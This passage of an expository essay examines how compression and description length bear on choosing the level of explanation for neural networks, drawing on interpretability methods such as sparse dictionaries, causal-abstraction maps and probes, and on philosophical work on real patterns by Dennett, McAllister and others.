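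A network's preferred output is always determined by its input, so an analyst who measures error only by the output can find a perfectly sharp corner in the trade-off curve that explains nothing about how the network works. A corner is more informative if the analyst also measures error in the intermediate steps or restricts the description to approved kinds of parts.

### Adding detail without starting again

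The choice of a level would also matter less if a fine description could extend a coarse one. In 1991 William Equitz and Thomas Cover worked out when a sender can do this without wasting bits, and they called it successive refinement. The sender first transmits the shortest coarse description that achieves a given error, and later adds just enough to reach a smaller error. No bits are wasted if the two messages together are no longer than the shortest single description with that smaller error.

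Equitz and Cover proved that a coarse description can be extended into a finer one, with both as short as possible for their accuracy, exactly when the best coarse description can be derived from the best fine one alone. Gaussian signals with squared error meet this condition, but some other sources do not.

Sending a coarse description before a finer one can waste bits. Suppose a number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best division into two parts cuts the range in half, and the best division into three cuts it into thirds. Naming the correct third directly takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If the sender first uses one bit to name the correct half, naming the third takes another 0.92 bits on average, because the middle third straddles the two halves. The total is 1.92 bits, about a third of a bit more than naming the third directly. Moving from halves to quarters would waste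 no bits, because each quarter lies within one half.

With ordinary dictionaries, some entries in a large dictionary combine pieces of several entries in a smaller one. An analyst who has described an activation with the small dictionary therefore can't always reach the large dictionary's description just by adding to it.

The nested dictionaries described earlier are built to avoid this, and the loss seems small. With HierarchicalTopK, the loss was less than two percentage points of variance explained. If losses remain this small for larger models and other kinds of parts, an analyst could keep the whole range of descriptions and choose how much detail to read for each question.

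## How far does the answer depend on the language of the description?

Every bit count so far depends on a chosen code, and the choice has changed some results. Coding features one at a time made splitting worthwhile in cases where joint coding gave the same length either way, and stating proportions in eighths changed which model of the coloured shapes was shortest. If a general enough language gave everyone nearly the same lengths, these differences would just be defects of particular codes. A theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, which allows any program as a description, seems to guarantee such agreement.

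### The invariance theorem

The length of the shortest program for a string x depends on the programming language. Write K_U(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of x in language U and K_V(x) for its value in language V. If both languages are universal, meaning that each can express any computation, there is a constant c such that for every x

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c.

To prove this, we write an interpreter for U in language V and put it in front of the shortest U program for x. The result is a V program for x that is longer by c, the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. An interpreter for V written in U gives a second constant, c′.

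The constant hardly matters for a very long string, but it can matter when choosing between two explanations, because that choice depends on the gap between their lengths. If explanation A is g bits shorter than B in language U, it could still be up to c + c′ − g bits longer in language V. The theorem guarantees that A is also shorter in V only if g is larger than c + c′.

Suppose each interpreter takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. The ranking of two explanations is then guaranteed to survive a change of language only if their lengths differ by more than 16,000 bits. Adding 25,000 entries to a dictionary for GPT-2 Small takes 134 million bits, a difference that would easily survive. ARC's full explanation of the logic circuit was only 84 bits shorter than the partial one, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would stay shorter in another language. The theorem leaves open the rankings of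 short explanations, which are the ones a person could remember.

The theorem doesn't limit the size of c either. For any explanation, someone can design a universal language in which a one-bit program prints it. That language looks rigged, because its interpreter contains the explanation, but there is no formal test for rigging. Someone studying the networks that add numbers using waves might reasonably prefer a language with a built-in command for waves, which would make wave-based explanations shorter.

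With enough data, statisticians can usually ignore the constant by which description lengths differ between languages. With enough activations to make the choice of language irrelevant, however, the shortest description of them is the network itself plus the input text, which doesn't explain the network.

### The price of coloured shapes

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so in practice researchers use much more restricted codes. The invariance theorem doesn't cover these codes, and the difference between the description lengths that two of them give can grow with every data point. Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes shows how much the choice of code matters.

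Now suppose the three colours and three shapes are equally common and independent. In the six-entry dictionary, each entry is active on a third of the pictures and takes 0.918 bits per picture when coded separately, for a total of 5.51 bits. In the dictionary of nine combinations, each entry is active on a ninth of the pictures and takes 0.503 bits, for a total of 4.53 bits. An ideal joint code needs only log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits per picture with either dictionary, because there are nine possible pictures, all equally likely.

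With separate coding, the nine combinations therefore take 0.98 fewer bits per picture, and with joint coding the two dictionaries take the same number. The six simple entries save bits only in sending the dictionary itself, which happens once. Each vector has four numbers, one for each neuron in the toy network's layer, so at 7 bits per number the three extra vectors take 84 bits. With separate coding, the larger dictionary makes up for this after 86 pictures, and with joint coding it never does.

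A third dictionary does better than both. If an analyst sets the decoder's constant vector b to the activation for a red circle, four entries are enough: one each for changing red to green, red to blue, circle to square and circle to triangle.

| Dictionary | L0 | Bits per picture, separate coding | Bits per picture, joint coding | Bits for the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six colours and shapes | 2 | 5.51 | 3.17 | 168 |
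| Nine combinations | 1 | 4.53 | 3.17 | 252 |
| Four changes to a red circle | 1.33 | 3.67 | 3.17 | 112 |

All three dictionaries also need b, which the last column leaves out. The four-entry dictionary has the shortest total under both codes, although it has no entry for "red" or "circle". The starting point could equally be a blue triangle, so there are nine such dictionaries of the same length, and there is no reason in the pictures to prefer one of them.

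A better code for the dictionaries would shrink the differences in the last column. Each of the nine combinations is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, much as a meta-SAE decomposes "Einstein" into a sum. A sender could therefore transmit the six colour and shape vectors and a short rule for pairing them.

*Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes three measures of simplicity: the number of entities, the description length relative to a background theory, and Kolmogorov complexity. It warns that these measures may rank explanations differently. With the coloured shapes, rankings differ even if we count only entities, because the four-entry dictionary has the fewest entries in total and the nine-entry one has the fewest in use. The background theory is what the reader already knows, so the sender need not explain it. A reader who knows the words "red" and "circle" may find the six-entry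 dictionary the easiest to learn, even though it takes the most bits per picture.

### Several explanations of one activation

The problem remains even with a fixed dictionary. In an earlier example, the same activation could be described as either f₁ + f₂ or (1 + α)f₁ + f₃, with equal error and equal L0. This matters because current feature labels often don't add up to the same meaning in both descriptions.

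Otherwise, the analyst needs a rule for choosing. One rule is to accept the encoder's output, but another encoder trained for the same dictionary might output the other decomposition. A second rule is to prefer the decomposition with the smaller sum of feature values, though it is hard to say why the sum is a better measure than, for instance, the sum of squares.

Description length provides a less arbitrary rule, but its answer depends on how often each feature is active. Suppose f₂ is active on 1% of inputs and f₃ on 5%. Ignoring the strengths, it takes 6.72 bits to report that f₂ is active and f₃ is not, and 4.34 bits to report the reverse, so the rule selects the decomposition with f₃. If f₂ is more common than f₃ in a different collection of texts, the rule selects the decomposition with f₂, even though the activation and the dictionary are the same. The rule gives one answer once the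 code is fixed, but the code depends on which texts the analyst chose.

### Representation cost and interpretation cost

Gauderis and colleagues try to account for the reader when measuring description length. They require an explanation to be faithful and also compositional, meaning that someone who understands each part and how the parts connect can work out what the whole does.

They draw a model as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, where each box computes a function. The explanation of a box must contain enough detail to reconstruct its function to within a tolerance ε. Because this applies to every box, it is stricter than asking for the right final output. The description length is then

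L = L_rep + L_int.

The representation cost, L_rep, is the number of bits needed to describe the diagram and the function in each box. The interpretation cost, L_int, is the number of bits needed to describe how those functions translate into terms the reader understands. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the sum of the two costs is an upper bound on the length of the explanation.

A small linear classifier illustrates the representation cost. It turns 64 input numbers into scores for two animals and two colours. Each box or wire takes 16 bits, and each weight takes 8.

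| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Three boxes, with colour partly using the animal pathway | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Three boxes, with separate pathways | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

Gauderis and colleagues remark that the exact constants matter less than the direction of the inequality. This is true of the last step, which removes a wire and eight weights. But compared with the single box, the diagram with separate pathways has 56 fewer weights and a total of six more boxes and wires, so it is shorter only if a box or wire takes less than about 9.3 times as many bits as a weight. At 100 bits per box or wire, the single box would give the shortest description.

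Because the classifier is linear, they could also have shortened the description under this code by merging the two boxes on the animal pathway into one. This would leave two boxes, five wires and 128 weights, or 1,136 bits. The answers would stay the same, but the diagram would no longer show an intermediate step that the original model performs. Only a requirement to be faithful to that step would rule out the merger.

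The parsimony criterion concerns replacing one diagram with another that has a lower representation term, L_rep. The total, L_rep + L_int, stays the same or falls exactly when the decrease in L_rep is at least as large as any increase in L_int. The criterion is hard to apply because nobody has a good way to measure L_int, which varies from reader to reader.

Gauderis and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the code for L_rep so that a shorter representation is never harder to interpret, and they call such a code comonotonic. If the code assigns a diagram M′ at least as high a probability as M, then L_int(M′) must be no larger than L_int(M). Any step that shortens the representation then meets the parsimony criterion. In practice, they would give higher probability to representations they expect people to understand, such as sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical ones.

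The guarantee is valid, but to check that a code is comonotonic, an analyst must already know which of any two descriptions people find easier, and an analyst who knew that would hardly need the code. Suppose people understand the six colours and shapes more easily than the nine combinations. Separate coding is then not comonotonic, because it gives the nine combinations a shorter description once there are more than a few dozen pictures. Joint coding plus the description length of the dictionary ranks these two dictionaries correctly, but we know this only because we assumed which one people find easier.

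The objection about language therefore now applies to the reader instead of the code. This is still some progress, because it makes the assumption explicit and because researchers can test experimentally which descriptions people understand, whereas no experiment could show that a code is the correct one. But L_rep, which Gauderis and colleagues describe as objective, is objective only after someone has chosen the code.

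They also argue that a comonotonic code would expose a model that people can't understand, because attempts to compress it would fail. Their definition doesn't ensure this, since it allows ties. If people found every description of a model equally hard to understand, L_int would be the same for all of them and every code would be comonotonic. A researcher could then keep shortening the representation without helping anyone understand the model.

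Dividing boxes into simpler ones could also require an enormous number of wires. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that any function a computer can compute efficiently breaks down into small steps whose number grows only polynomially. This rules out exponential growth, but a polynomial number of steps can still be too many for anyone to follow.

### Explanatory optimism

A code that rewards sparsity because people understand sparse things is useful only if the network contains something people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this assumption explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, given enough time and good explanations, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. The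 assumption would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no explanation could convey to a person.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present this as a conjecture and offer no arguments for it. They leave open which class of systems it covers and how to measure "most". They do suggest that an explanation should be relatively short, with a length that grows more slowly than the number of parameters and doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Like the invariance theorem, this is a statement about growth, so it sets no limit for any single network. It could hold for a family of networks even if each explanation were thousands of pages long.

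Explanatory optimism wouldn't settle the level of description either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves argue that the best explanation depends on its readers' concepts and goals. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept less detail than someone who has to guarantee its safety. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that the analyst must also choose how to measure precision. Anyone who uses an SAE also assumes that features are sparse and linear and, with some popular designs, that a feature with a small value is seldom important.

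Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that each network has a unique explanation, which consists of the computations the network performs on its learned representations. Their argument resembles a well-known one for scientific theories. They argue that it would be a miracle if a network predicted new data extremely well but its internal structure bore no relation to the world. Similarly, it would be a miracle if an explanation correctly predicted the activations at every layer but had nothing to do with how the network works.

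This is a good reason to trust an explanation that passes such tests, but it doesn't show that only one can pass. Dictionaries with 12,288 and 49,152 entries might both predict activations well, with different levels of error, and neither success would have to be a coincidence. Even if the network has one complete explanation, people will read a compressed version, so someone still has to decide how much to compress it and what terms to use.

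### Matching a network to almost any algorithm

Some researchers begin with a short algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. They look for an alignment map φ that translates a layer's activation into another list of numbers, and they assign some of those numbers to each variable in the algorithm. To test the variable "the picture is blue" in the blue-square algorithm, they run the network on a red square, replace the numbers for this variable with those from a blue circle, translate the result back into an activation and run the rest of the network. If the network carries out the algorithm, it should now answer "yes", as the algorithm would.

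Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. If the network behaves as the algorithm does under all such swaps, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Researchers usually require φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They prove that a perfect map exists between a network and any algorithm for the same task if:

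- there are at most countably many inputs
- every layer gives different inputs different activations
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible answer
- the algorithm's steps can be fitted into the order of the network's layers
- the network solves the task.

The map can succeed without revealing anything about how the network works. No two inputs share an activation, so φ can in effect identify each input from its activation, and the translation back can supply an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

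They also trained such maps. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of vectors and must output whether the vectors match in both pairs or in neither, as opposed to in only one. With linear maps, accuracy dropped in the third layer, which could have been evidence about where the network makes each comparison. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

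Another task was to work out who receives something in a sentence, for example when Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away. Sutter and colleagues used four sizes of the Pythia language models, and only the two larger ones learn the task. But nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem doesn't predict this result, because it assumes that the network can solve the task. The result suggests that the solution came from the map itself.

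These maps failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences. In the task with four vectors, accuracy also stayed near 50% for an algorithm that begins by copying the first vector, probably because the map was too small.

A match with an algorithm is therefore weak evidence unless the map is simple, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade the map's simplicity against its accuracy. They found that simple maps worked better as training went on, and that the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the largest model's performance. This makes linear maps seem more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

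Gauderis and colleagues propose looking for simple decompositions before comparing them with algorithms. This leaves fewer maps to consider, but what counts as simple still depends on the code.

### Charging for the map

One way to compare maps is by description length, the number of bits needed to state φ. In a layer of 16 neurons, specifying which eight hold a variable takes about 13.7 bits. A rotation of the whole layer has 120 free parameters, so stating it at 7 bits per parameter takes 840 bits. A nonlinear map made of many such layers would take far more.

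Like a dictionary, though, a map has to be described only once. A swap with two equally likely answers can save at most one bit, so the rotation needs at least 840 swaps to save as many bits as it takes to describe, but an analyst can easily run a million. A nonlinear map that kept giving the right answers would also eventually save more bits than it takes to describe, even on a random network.

The length of the map is more useful for comparing networks. If a trained network needs a much shorter map than a random network of the same design, the difference probably reflects something that training produced in the network. By the invariance theorem, a change of language can't reverse the comparison if the difference is large enough.

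The philosopher Tyler Millhouse proposed a similar criterion in 2019 to address an argument by Hilary Putnam and others that even a rock carries out any computation you like, if you can read its physical states in a sufficiently contrived way. Millhouse treats an interpretation as a pair of functions, one mapping the states of the physical system to the states of an abstract machine and the other mapping the machine's inputs to interventions on the system. The interpretation must also be right about what would happen under other inputs. Among interpretations that meet this condition, Millhouse prefers the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity.

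Contrived maps between a network and an algorithm passed the activation swaps used by Sutter and colleagues, even though those swaps test what would happen under other conditions. This suggests that a criterion combining such tests with simplicity relies mainly on simplicity to exclude contrived interpretations. But when two interpretations are close in length, the choice of description language can still decide which is shorter, because it can change their lengths by up to an additive constant.

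In 2020 Elena Voita and Ivan Titov introduced a computable measure for probes, a simpler kind of map. A probe is a classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from an activation. A powerful probe can learn almost any labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how accessible the property is. Voita and Titov instead count the bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations.

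In one version, the sender transmits a first batch of labels without any help. Both sides then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain the probe after every batch, so with k possible labels and n₁ labels in the first batch, the total is

n₁ × log₂ k + Σ −log₂ p(next batch, given a probe trained on all earlier batches).

The sender never transmits the probe's weights, because the receiver can train an identical probe. A property that is hard to extract still takes more bits, since the probe predicts badly for longer. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, each taking one bit until the probe has learned the property and 0.1 bits afterwards. A property that the probe learns from 100 examples takes 190 bits, and a property that it learns from 800 examples takes 820 bits, even if the final accuracy is the same. Voita and Titov found this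 measure more informative than accuracy and less sensitive to the probe's settings.

The same count could be applied to alignment maps. A map that had memorised particular names would do badly on new ones, and each new name would lengthen the description. However, a probe shows only that information is present, whereas swaps and Millhouse's criterion also test the effects of interventions. The count also still depends on the choice of language, which is now part of the probe's design and training. A property that lies along a curve may take many bits with a linear probe but few with a probe designed for curves.

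### Observers with limited computation

Kolmogorov complexity also does not measure how long a program takes to run. The network plus the text may be the shortest exact description of GPT-2 Small's activations, but a person would need almost four years to process a single token by doing one multiplication per second, with one multiplication for each of the network's 124 million weights. Gauderis and colleagues object that Kolmogorov complexity is a poor model of human readers because it assumes unlimited computation. They point to a measure called epiplexity for future work.

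Marc Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity in 2026 to measure how much structure an observer with limited computation can learn from data. It begins with a time limit T. Among the programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within that limit, one looks for the program P that minimises

length of P + average of −log₂ P(X).

Epiplexity is the length of the best program. Time-bounded entropy measures the part of the data that still looks random to an observer with limited computing time. Together they form a two-part code that excludes slow models.

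A pseudorandom number generator turns a short seed into millions of binary digits that look like coin tosses. The digits have low Kolmogorov complexity, because the generator and the seed are enough to reproduce them. But an observer who can't work out the seed within the time limit can only guess, so the time-bounded entropy is about one bit per digit and the epiplexity is close to zero.

In interpretability, a limit on computation close to what a person can manage would stop the network from counting as its own best description. The best program within that limit might then be one a person could work through. This is only a possibility so far, because Finzi and colleagues developed epiplexity to measure what models can learn from data, not to choose among explanations of a network.

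A time limit T may also make the choice of language more important. An interpreter adds running time as well as length, so a program that is fast enough in one language may be too slow in another, and the invariance theorem no longer applies in its simple form. The analyst must also choose T. A longer limit allows descriptions that take more steps to run, so the preferred level could change with T even if the network, data and code stayed the same.

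## Is a pattern more real because it compresses better?

Philosophers were arguing about what a short description reveals before anyone used compression to explain neural networks. Their dispute began with whether beliefs are real. People predict one another very well by assuming that others have beliefs and desires, yet nobody has located a belief in a brain. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that beliefs are patterns in how people behave, and he used compression to define when a pattern is real.

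### Bars in a field of dots

Dennett's first example is a set of six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. One program printed them all by drawing five black bars (ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row) and letting random noise change some of the dots. In one picture the bars are almost perfect, in others they are speckled, and in the last nobody can see them.

Sending a picture of 900 black or white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits, whatever the picture shows. If it shows bars, a sender can instead describe the bars and then correct the dots that don't fit. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, even if nobody has thought of it yet. He suggests listing the exceptions, but each position takes about 9.8 bits, so the list saves nothing once more than about a tenth of the dots are exceptions.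 An ideal code based on how often exceptions occur takes fewer bits.

| Dots changed | Bits to list the exceptions | Bits with an ideal code |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 | 73 |
| 10% | 883 | 422 |
| 25% | 2,208 | 730 |
| 50% | 4,416 | 900 |

Describing the bars takes a few more bits. At 25% noise the bars are still real by Dennett's test, but only because there is a more efficient code than his list of exceptions. At 50% noise, no code can use the bars to shorten the description. Dennett would rather say that there is no pattern in that case, even though the same program printed the picture.

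He also deals with the trick of naming the pictures A to F and sending a single letter. A general system of names has to cover every possible picture of 900 dots, so some names would be as long as the dot-by-dot description.

Two people can find different patterns in the same dots. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the colour of each new dot. Jones relies on the plain bars and accepts many errors. Brown has noticed some order in those errors and uses a more complicated rule that is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says that his pattern is more real. Jones replies that his own rule is easier to use, lets him place more bets, and is making him just as rich. Dennett sees no reason to call either of them wrong. The choice between their patterns depends on how much errors cost and how much effort a person can spare.

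Brown's pattern would rank higher by total description length. If Jones is wrong about 25% of the dots, correcting his errors takes 730 bits per picture, while correcting Brown's takes 258. For a single picture, Brown's rule therefore gives the shorter exact description unless it takes more than 472 extra bits to state. With enough pictures, its description is always shorter. Dennett could have ranked the two patterns this way, but he uses compression only as a threshold. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it gives a shorter description than listing every dot, and shortening the description further doesn't make the pattern more real.

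### Gliders and chess moves

The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, has no noise. One rule determines everything that happens on its grid of cells, each of which is either on or off. If two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell will be on at the next step, and otherwise it will be off.

A glider is an arrangement of five cells that reappears after four steps, slightly further along a diagonal, so it seems to move even though the cells stay in place. An eater is an arrangement that destroys gliders that run into it and then returns to its original shape. Someone who knows about gliders and eaters can predict what large arrangements will do without working out every cell, though stray cells can spoil the prediction.

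Gliders and eaters could form a general-purpose computer. A self-reproducing machine containing one would need about 10 trillion cells. Dennett observes that if the computer were playing chess, someone could predict its future by tracking its cells, by tracking its symbols and machine states, or by assuming it will make sensible chess moves. The last method is by far the easiest, but it is risky because the program may play badly.

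These higher levels mainly save calculation. The rule and the starting arrangement fix the whole history, so gliders can shorten the description of the start but not of anything that follows. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so by that measure the level of chess moves would hardly matter. Dennett's bit counts therefore work better for the bars than for the gliders. To explain why gliders are worth recognising, he has to assume an observer who has limited time or accepts approximate predictions.

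### Leaving out redundant patterns

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross set a stricter standard than Dennett's. They required a real pattern to support predictions about unobserved cases and to be necessary for a complete description of the data.

Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, restate this definition in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. Ladyman and Ross used logical depth, the number of steps the shortest program takes to run. Let K(D) be the length of the shortest program that outputs the data D, and K(D|P) the length of the shortest program that does so when given P as an extra input. P is then real if, for some dataset D, K(D|P) is smaller than K(D) and nothing simpler than P is enough to produce all of D.

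Suñé and Martínez then show that this excludes too little. In their example, D is 600 megabytes of random digits followed by an exact copy. The first 200 megabytes of the digits are a real pattern in D, since they occur twice. If 200 megabytes of unrelated noise are added to that pattern, the padded version helps to describe D exactly as much as the original pattern does, and nothing much shorter than 600 megabytes can produce all of D. The padded version therefore counts as real, although half of it is useless.

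Their remedy is to compare patterns with each other. A pattern Q is dispensable if there is a simpler pattern P such that

K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P),

which means that someone who already has P gains nothing from Q. A pattern is real if there is some dataset for which it helps and is not dispensable. The padded pattern now fails, because the original 200 megabytes do the same work.

This test excludes padding, but it doesn't select a level. All 600 megabytes pass, and so do the first 200 and the first 100. Jones's and Brown's patterns can both pass. Neither makes the other dispensable, because Brown's covers everything in Jones's but is more complicated, and Jones's leaves out the order that Brown noticed. Suñé and Martínez also admit that anyone can make a random string count as real by writing it twice and calling the result a dataset. They want to allow only data from actual research, but they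 leave open what qualifies.

Tyler Millhouse's "Really Real Patterns" (2021) treats a pattern's reality as a matter of degree. As the Santa Fe Institute summarises it, the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be. To see a face in a cloud, for instance, a viewer has to ignore most of the cloud. Someone can read bars into any of Dennett's pictures by specifying which dots to change. Specifying them takes about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and 900 bits if half are.

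Of these proposals, Millhouse's comes closest to saying that better compression makes a pattern more real. But ranking interpretations by simplicity doesn't determine how simple an interpretation has to be. As with his criterion for physical computation, which of two close candidates ranks higher can also depend on the description language.

### Separating regularity from noise

If every object had one correct division into regularities and accidents, that division would determine how much detail an explanation should include. The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd define an object's effective complexity as the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities. A picture of random dots has high Kolmogorov complexity but almost no effective complexity, because it has no regularities to describe. A picture of bars covered in random speckles has the same effective complexity as the bars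 alone.

James McAllister objected in 2003 that this division isn't unique, because the same data contain a different pattern for each amount of noise an investigator accepts. *Is any pattern nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) illustrates the point with mean sea level, which is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. It is some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because mass is unevenly spread inside the Earth. At the Panama Canal, it is about 0.2 metres higher on the Pacific side than on the Atlantic side, a difference oceanographers attribute to local factors such as currents, winds and water density.

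Someone who describes only the Earth's flattened shape treats smaller departures from that shape as noise. A description that includes them has a more complicated pattern and less noise. All of these patterns have known causes, so there is no reason to call one real and the others illusions.

McAllister now goes much further and argues that all patterns are real. Any dataset E can be written as any pattern A plus a remainder, E − A. He reasons that since the world causes the whole of E, some subset of E's causes must be responsible for A. He rejects a noise limit for real patterns, such as 10%, because a convention can't determine what exists. He also rejects successful prediction as a test, because a pattern that fits new data badly is still present in them, with more noise.

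The argument about causes doesn't work as it stands. If two causes each add 5 to a measurement of 10, we can write 10 as 3 + 7, but no subset of the causes contributed 3.

McAllister's argument against compression has a similar weakness. He imagines data containing a real pattern and a bogus one, where the real one compresses the data better. Someone could then rearrange the other causes of the data until the bogus pattern compressed the data better. But for that to happen, the rearranged causes would normally have to help produce the bogus pattern, so it would no longer be bogus in the new data.

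The objection from 2003 still holds even if not every arbitrary pattern is real. It requires only that several patterns each shorten the description at a different noise level, as the patterns in sea level do.

### Can the data mark out a noise level?

The best reply to McAllister is that the data themselves make some noise levels stand out. In his own example, the difference due to the Earth's rotation is over 130 times as large as the one due to its uneven mass, or about 18,000 times when squared. By the test of scale separation used earlier, a description that stops at the flattened shape would stay the best over at least an 18,000-fold range in the weight given to error. Investigators with very different standards would therefore stop there without having agreed on any convention.

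This reply works only if the data have such a gap in scale under every reasonable measure of error. The sea probably has no such gap between 150 metres and 0.2 metres, because uneven masses inside the Earth come in many sizes. Data with two gaps would also identify two levels rather than one.

A noise level could also stand out because the data left over contain no further regularity. This is the idea behind Kolmogorov's structure function, and it worked for the picture of a cross to which researchers had added random noise. It is harder to know that nothing regular remains in scientific data. McAllister describes how astronomers studying starlight disregarded the traces that atmospheric ozone left in their records. In 2005 Elizabeth Griffin used those traces to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

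Even a perfect separation of regular from random could leave out patterns that scientists care about. Suñé and Martínez give the example of the worm *C. elegans*, where clusters of the DNA bases A and T recur roughly every ten bases in about 10% of the genome. These clusters seem to help inserted genes stay active in the worm's reproductive cells. But their spacing and choice of bases are probably partly accidental, so this method would treat them partly as noise.

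Prediction offers another possible boundary between pattern and noise. The Bactra Review's review of Dennett's essay collection *Brainchildren* mentions a technique for building the smallest model that predicts a signal as well as its patterns allow. Whatever that model can't predict would count as noise, so the investigator wouldn't choose the amount. But this gives an intermediate level only if the source is partly random. The Game of Life has no randomness, so its best predictor is the rule for single cells, which leaves no noise. The boundary would then be at the finest level, and gliders would be only a convenience.

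### Many levels, a purpose or one set of joints

Dennett believes that several levels can be equally real. He imagines two people who interpret a woman, Ella, differently and sometimes make opposite predictions about her, even about a momentous decision. Both predict well over the long run, and each treats their own mistakes as noise. He thinks there may be no deeper fact about which person has described Ella's real beliefs. An observer then chooses between the two patterns on practical grounds, but both exist whether or not anyone chooses them.

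Wallace (2024) applies the idea of real patterns to physics, where one theory may describe matter as particles and another, at a larger scale, as a continuous substance. He thinks real patterns explain only part of how such descriptions fit together. To explain the rest, he treats mathematical structure as more basic than any list of things that exist. McAllister holds the most extreme version of this position, since he suspects the world has as many structures as data have patterns.

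Ladyman and Ross are harder to place because their definition of a real pattern has been read in two ways. According to McAllister, they wanted to avoid both counting a huge number of patterns as real and making reality depend on the observer's tolerance for noise. He reads their definition as allowing only one real pattern per dataset. As Suñé and Martínez state it, however, the definition allows a great many, so it fits the view that there are many levels better than the view that there is one.

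Another position is that the right level depends on one's purpose. Céspedes and Fuentes (2019), in *Effective complexity*, accept McAllister's point that the relevant regularities aren't unique, but reply that an object could still have one value of effective complexity given a properly defined context of investigation. That value would be informative about the context as well as the object.

A pattern isn't useful just because someone has a purpose for it, though. Dennett remarks that although people have got rich by selling the elaborate patterns astrologers find in events, no one has got rich by betting on them.

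The remaining position is that nature has its own divisions, which Plato compared to joints, and that a good description follows them. Dennett attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. For Fodor, beliefs are real only if the brain contains a clean version of the pattern we see through the noise of behaviour, much as Dennett's program contained perfect bars.

Dennett answers with another set of pictures, which he made by scattering black dots most densely around five positions, then repeatedly picking a small group of neighbouring dots at random and giving them all the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although the process never contained perfect bars. A clear pattern is therefore not enough to show that a perfect version underlies it.

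Braun and colleagues, who developed APD, also write of joints. They accept that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network can be perfectly accurate, but object that it "fails to carve the network at its joints" because it is needlessly long and uses parts with several unrelated roles. They think components that are faithful, simple and used only a few at a time would deserve to be called the network's underlying mechanisms. But they also write that it is unclear how to find such mechanisms, "if such mechanisms exist".

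Bushnaq and colleagues, who developed VPD, are similarly cautious. They call components that meet their criteria strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. In another footnote, they say that leaving nearly idle circuits out of a description makes it shorter but still mostly faithful, and that this trade-off is usually worth it to them, which is a judgement about what the description is for.

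Their caution about larger networks makes sense given Dennett's two sets of pictures. Researchers know in advance what parts a toy network should have, but they don't know this for a language model. Training could have given the model distinct mechanisms with some interference between them, or only regularities that look distinct from a distance, like the bars in the second set.
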